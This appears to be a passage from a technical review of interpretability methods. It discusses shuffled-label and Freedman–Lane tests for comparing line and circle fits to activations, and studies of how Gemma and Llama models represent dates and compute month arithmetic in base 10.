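### Shuffling labels to test the gap

A researcher can use shuffled labels to test the comparison itself, not just the winning shape.

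1. Fit every candidate with the true labels. Record the gap between the best score and the second-best.
2. Shuffle the distinct labels, so that prompts with the same label stay together.
3. Refit every candidate and record the gap again, whichever shapes now come first and second.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the true one.

If the comparison covers several layers, step 3 has to repeat the search over those layers. The test corrects for any advantage a shape has when the labels are unrelated to the activations. It can't correct for the circle's advantage among good fits, because shuffled labels rarely produce a good fit, so a score such as R² is safer.

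A larger problem is that, under the null hypothesis, the labels still have no order at all. Rejecting it doesn't show that the winning shape is correct or that the runner-up is wrong. The following calculations use encoding fits to 100 evenly spaced labels, with a line and a one-turn circle as the only candidates.

| Where the points lie | R², line | R², circle |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 | 0.61 |
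| Helix, 70% of variance along the line and 30% in the circle | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Three quarters of a circle, with a gap between the ends | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Labels shuffled, average | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the third row, the circle wins by 0.31, far more than shuffling could produce, even though the curve is open and its last label isn't next to its first. The circle wins only because the list of shapes doesn't include an open arc. In the second row, the line wins by 0.07, which is also more than most shuffles would give. Someone who relied on that result alone would conclude that the points form a line and miss the circle.

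Testing whether a line is enough requires a null hypothesis in which the line is real. One way to construct it is the Freedman–Lane procedure, with the line as the nuisance variable. For the helix, a circle fitted to the resulting data would have an average R² of 0.79 × 0.61 + 0.21 × 0.02 = 0.49. The observed R² is 0.73, so the data clearly contain something besides the line. Shuffling the labels can't show this, because it destroys the line and leaves the circle with an average R² of 0.02.

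A gentle bend can pass for a circle under the Freedman–Lane procedure, so researchers should simulate smooth deviations instead when a bend is plausible. The reverse test starts with the circle and checks whether adding a line improves the fit. If the tests reject both the line alone and the circle alone, as they would for a helix, the shape is either a combination or one that isn't among the candidates.

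### A date circle that the model could do without

Even if a circle clearly fits the activations better than other shapes, the model may not use it. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) tested whether it does with questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 42 per cent correctly.

They trained a circular probe to predict the cosine and sine of the day of the year, using 365 dates in ten sentence templates. At layer 1, the probe had an R² of 0.98 on held-out prompts. They then removed the probe's directions from the activations and asked the model the duration questions again. Accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points, about as little as when they removed random directions.

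The high R² is limited evidence for a circle, because a probe could score well by recognizing only the month. If it placed every date in the middle of its month, its R² would be 0.977, since a month covers only a twelfth of the circle. As with the weekday prompts, every label appeared in both training and test data, so a probe could do this with the months in any order if the activations keep the twelve names separate. An untrained copy of another model, Pythia 1.4B, reached 0.956. A suitable control would shuffle the twelve months as blocks and keep the days within each month in order. At later layers, Gemma's R² rose to 0.996, which requires some information about the day within the month.

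Fadnavis and colleagues also looked for loops in the full set of activations and found no more than in randomized data. A strong loop appeared only after they projected the activations onto the probe's plane. A fair control would refit that plane to the randomized data.

For comparison, they trained a four-dimensional subspace at the same layer so that removing it would do as much damage as possible. Removing it lowered accuracy from 42 per cent to zero, while removing random four-dimensional subspaces lowered it by 0.04 points on average. The trained subspace was at about 88 degrees to the probe's directions, but most pairs of small subspaces in 2,304 dimensions are also almost perpendicular.

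They conclude that the model computes durations with directions that the probe doesn't use. The removal experiment supports the weaker claim that the model doesn't depend on this particular plane. A model can store the same date in several directions and still work when one is removed. Two methods designed to erase linearly readable information also left accuracy about the same, which makes such redundancy less likely but doesn't exclude it.

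The trained subspace is harder to interpret, because an optimizer selected it for the damage that removing it caused. After it was removed, the model's answers no longer even began with a number. At layer 1, the sparse autoencoder features that matched it most closely responded to forms of the verb "to be", so it may partly represent the wording of the question. But removing it did not disable the model generally, since it had no effect on simple sums or counting and lowered the score on a set of subtraction-like questions by only ten points.

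### Month arithmetic in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail how a model can represent a cycle and calculate without using it. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 per cent of month questions, 92 per cent of weekday questions and 97 per cent of hour questions.

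The model could find the month six months after August in two obvious ways. It could move six steps around a circle of twelve months, which is arithmetic modulo 12. Or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. Both methods give the same answer, but only the second produces the number 14 along the way.

To find where the model combines its inputs, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search in its usual form, which looks for a small subspace whose contents can be copied from one prompt to another to change the answer in a predicted way. Just before the feed-forward block in layer 18, swaps of the starting month or the offset at the last token succeeded over 95 per cent of the time. Just after the block, swaps of the starting month succeeded far less often, while swaps of the answer worked almost every time. The same layer combined the inputs for ordinary sums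 such as "6+8=".

They then copied activations between the two kinds of question.

| Copied from | Copied into | Expected answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6+8=" | Any month question | February | About as accurate as the model's normal answers |
| "Six months after August" | Any addition | 14 | Over 60% correct, counting answers such as 114; never a month |

The second row is the stronger evidence. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but after copying they produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced them modulo 12. Even for month questions that the model had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the copied activation produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases.

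The model represents the sums on circles, but with the periods of decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition and recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they changed the activations along the directions the probes found, the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours shifted to the expected ones, though the change had to be ten times its natural size. They also found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the block, that write to these directions. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in the block reduced it only to 86 per cent.

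A comparison of shapes at layer 18 could easily have missed that the model keeps sums of 2 and 14 apart. If the researcher labels each activation with the answer month and tries only shapes with twelve positions, both sums get the same label. The comparison needs the right label as well as the right shape, and here the right label is the sum before the model turns it into a month.

Circular probes found the months, weekdays and hours on circles at the position of the starting word. At the end of the prompt, they found no reliable circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. By itself, this is weak evidence against a circle at layer 18, because the probes used only five principal components and a circle could lie outside them. The copying experiments don't have that weakness, but they cover one model and one kind of question, and they don't show how the model turns 14 into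 February.

### Why editing a weekday circle can still change the answer

Engels and colleagues changed models' answers by editing weekday and month circles, but they made these edits at the position of the starting day, mostly before the model copies that day to the end of the prompt. The addition that Feucht and colleagues found happens later, at the end of the prompt. If an early edit turns Monday into Friday, the model will start its calculation from Friday, whether it then moves around a circle or adds ordinary numbers. The two results are therefore compatible, since the model can get the starting day from the circle without using the circle to do the arithmetic.

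The date experiments conflict more directly. Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the subspace their method found in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model's accuracy at comparing dates fell steadily as they increased the noise, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Fadnavis and colleagues removed a similar kind of subspace from an early layer of Gemma 2 2B and saw almost no change.

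The difference may come from the model or the task, since finding the earliest date differs from counting days. The type of edit probably matters too. Removing a direction removes one source of information, but the model may have others. Adding noise can introduce a wrong date, which the model may use even if the correct one is available elsewhere. Running both edits on the same subspace in the same model would separate these explanations. Repeating them with a subspace fitted to shuffled dates would show whether the calendar order matters or whether any subspace that distinguishes the dates has the same effect.
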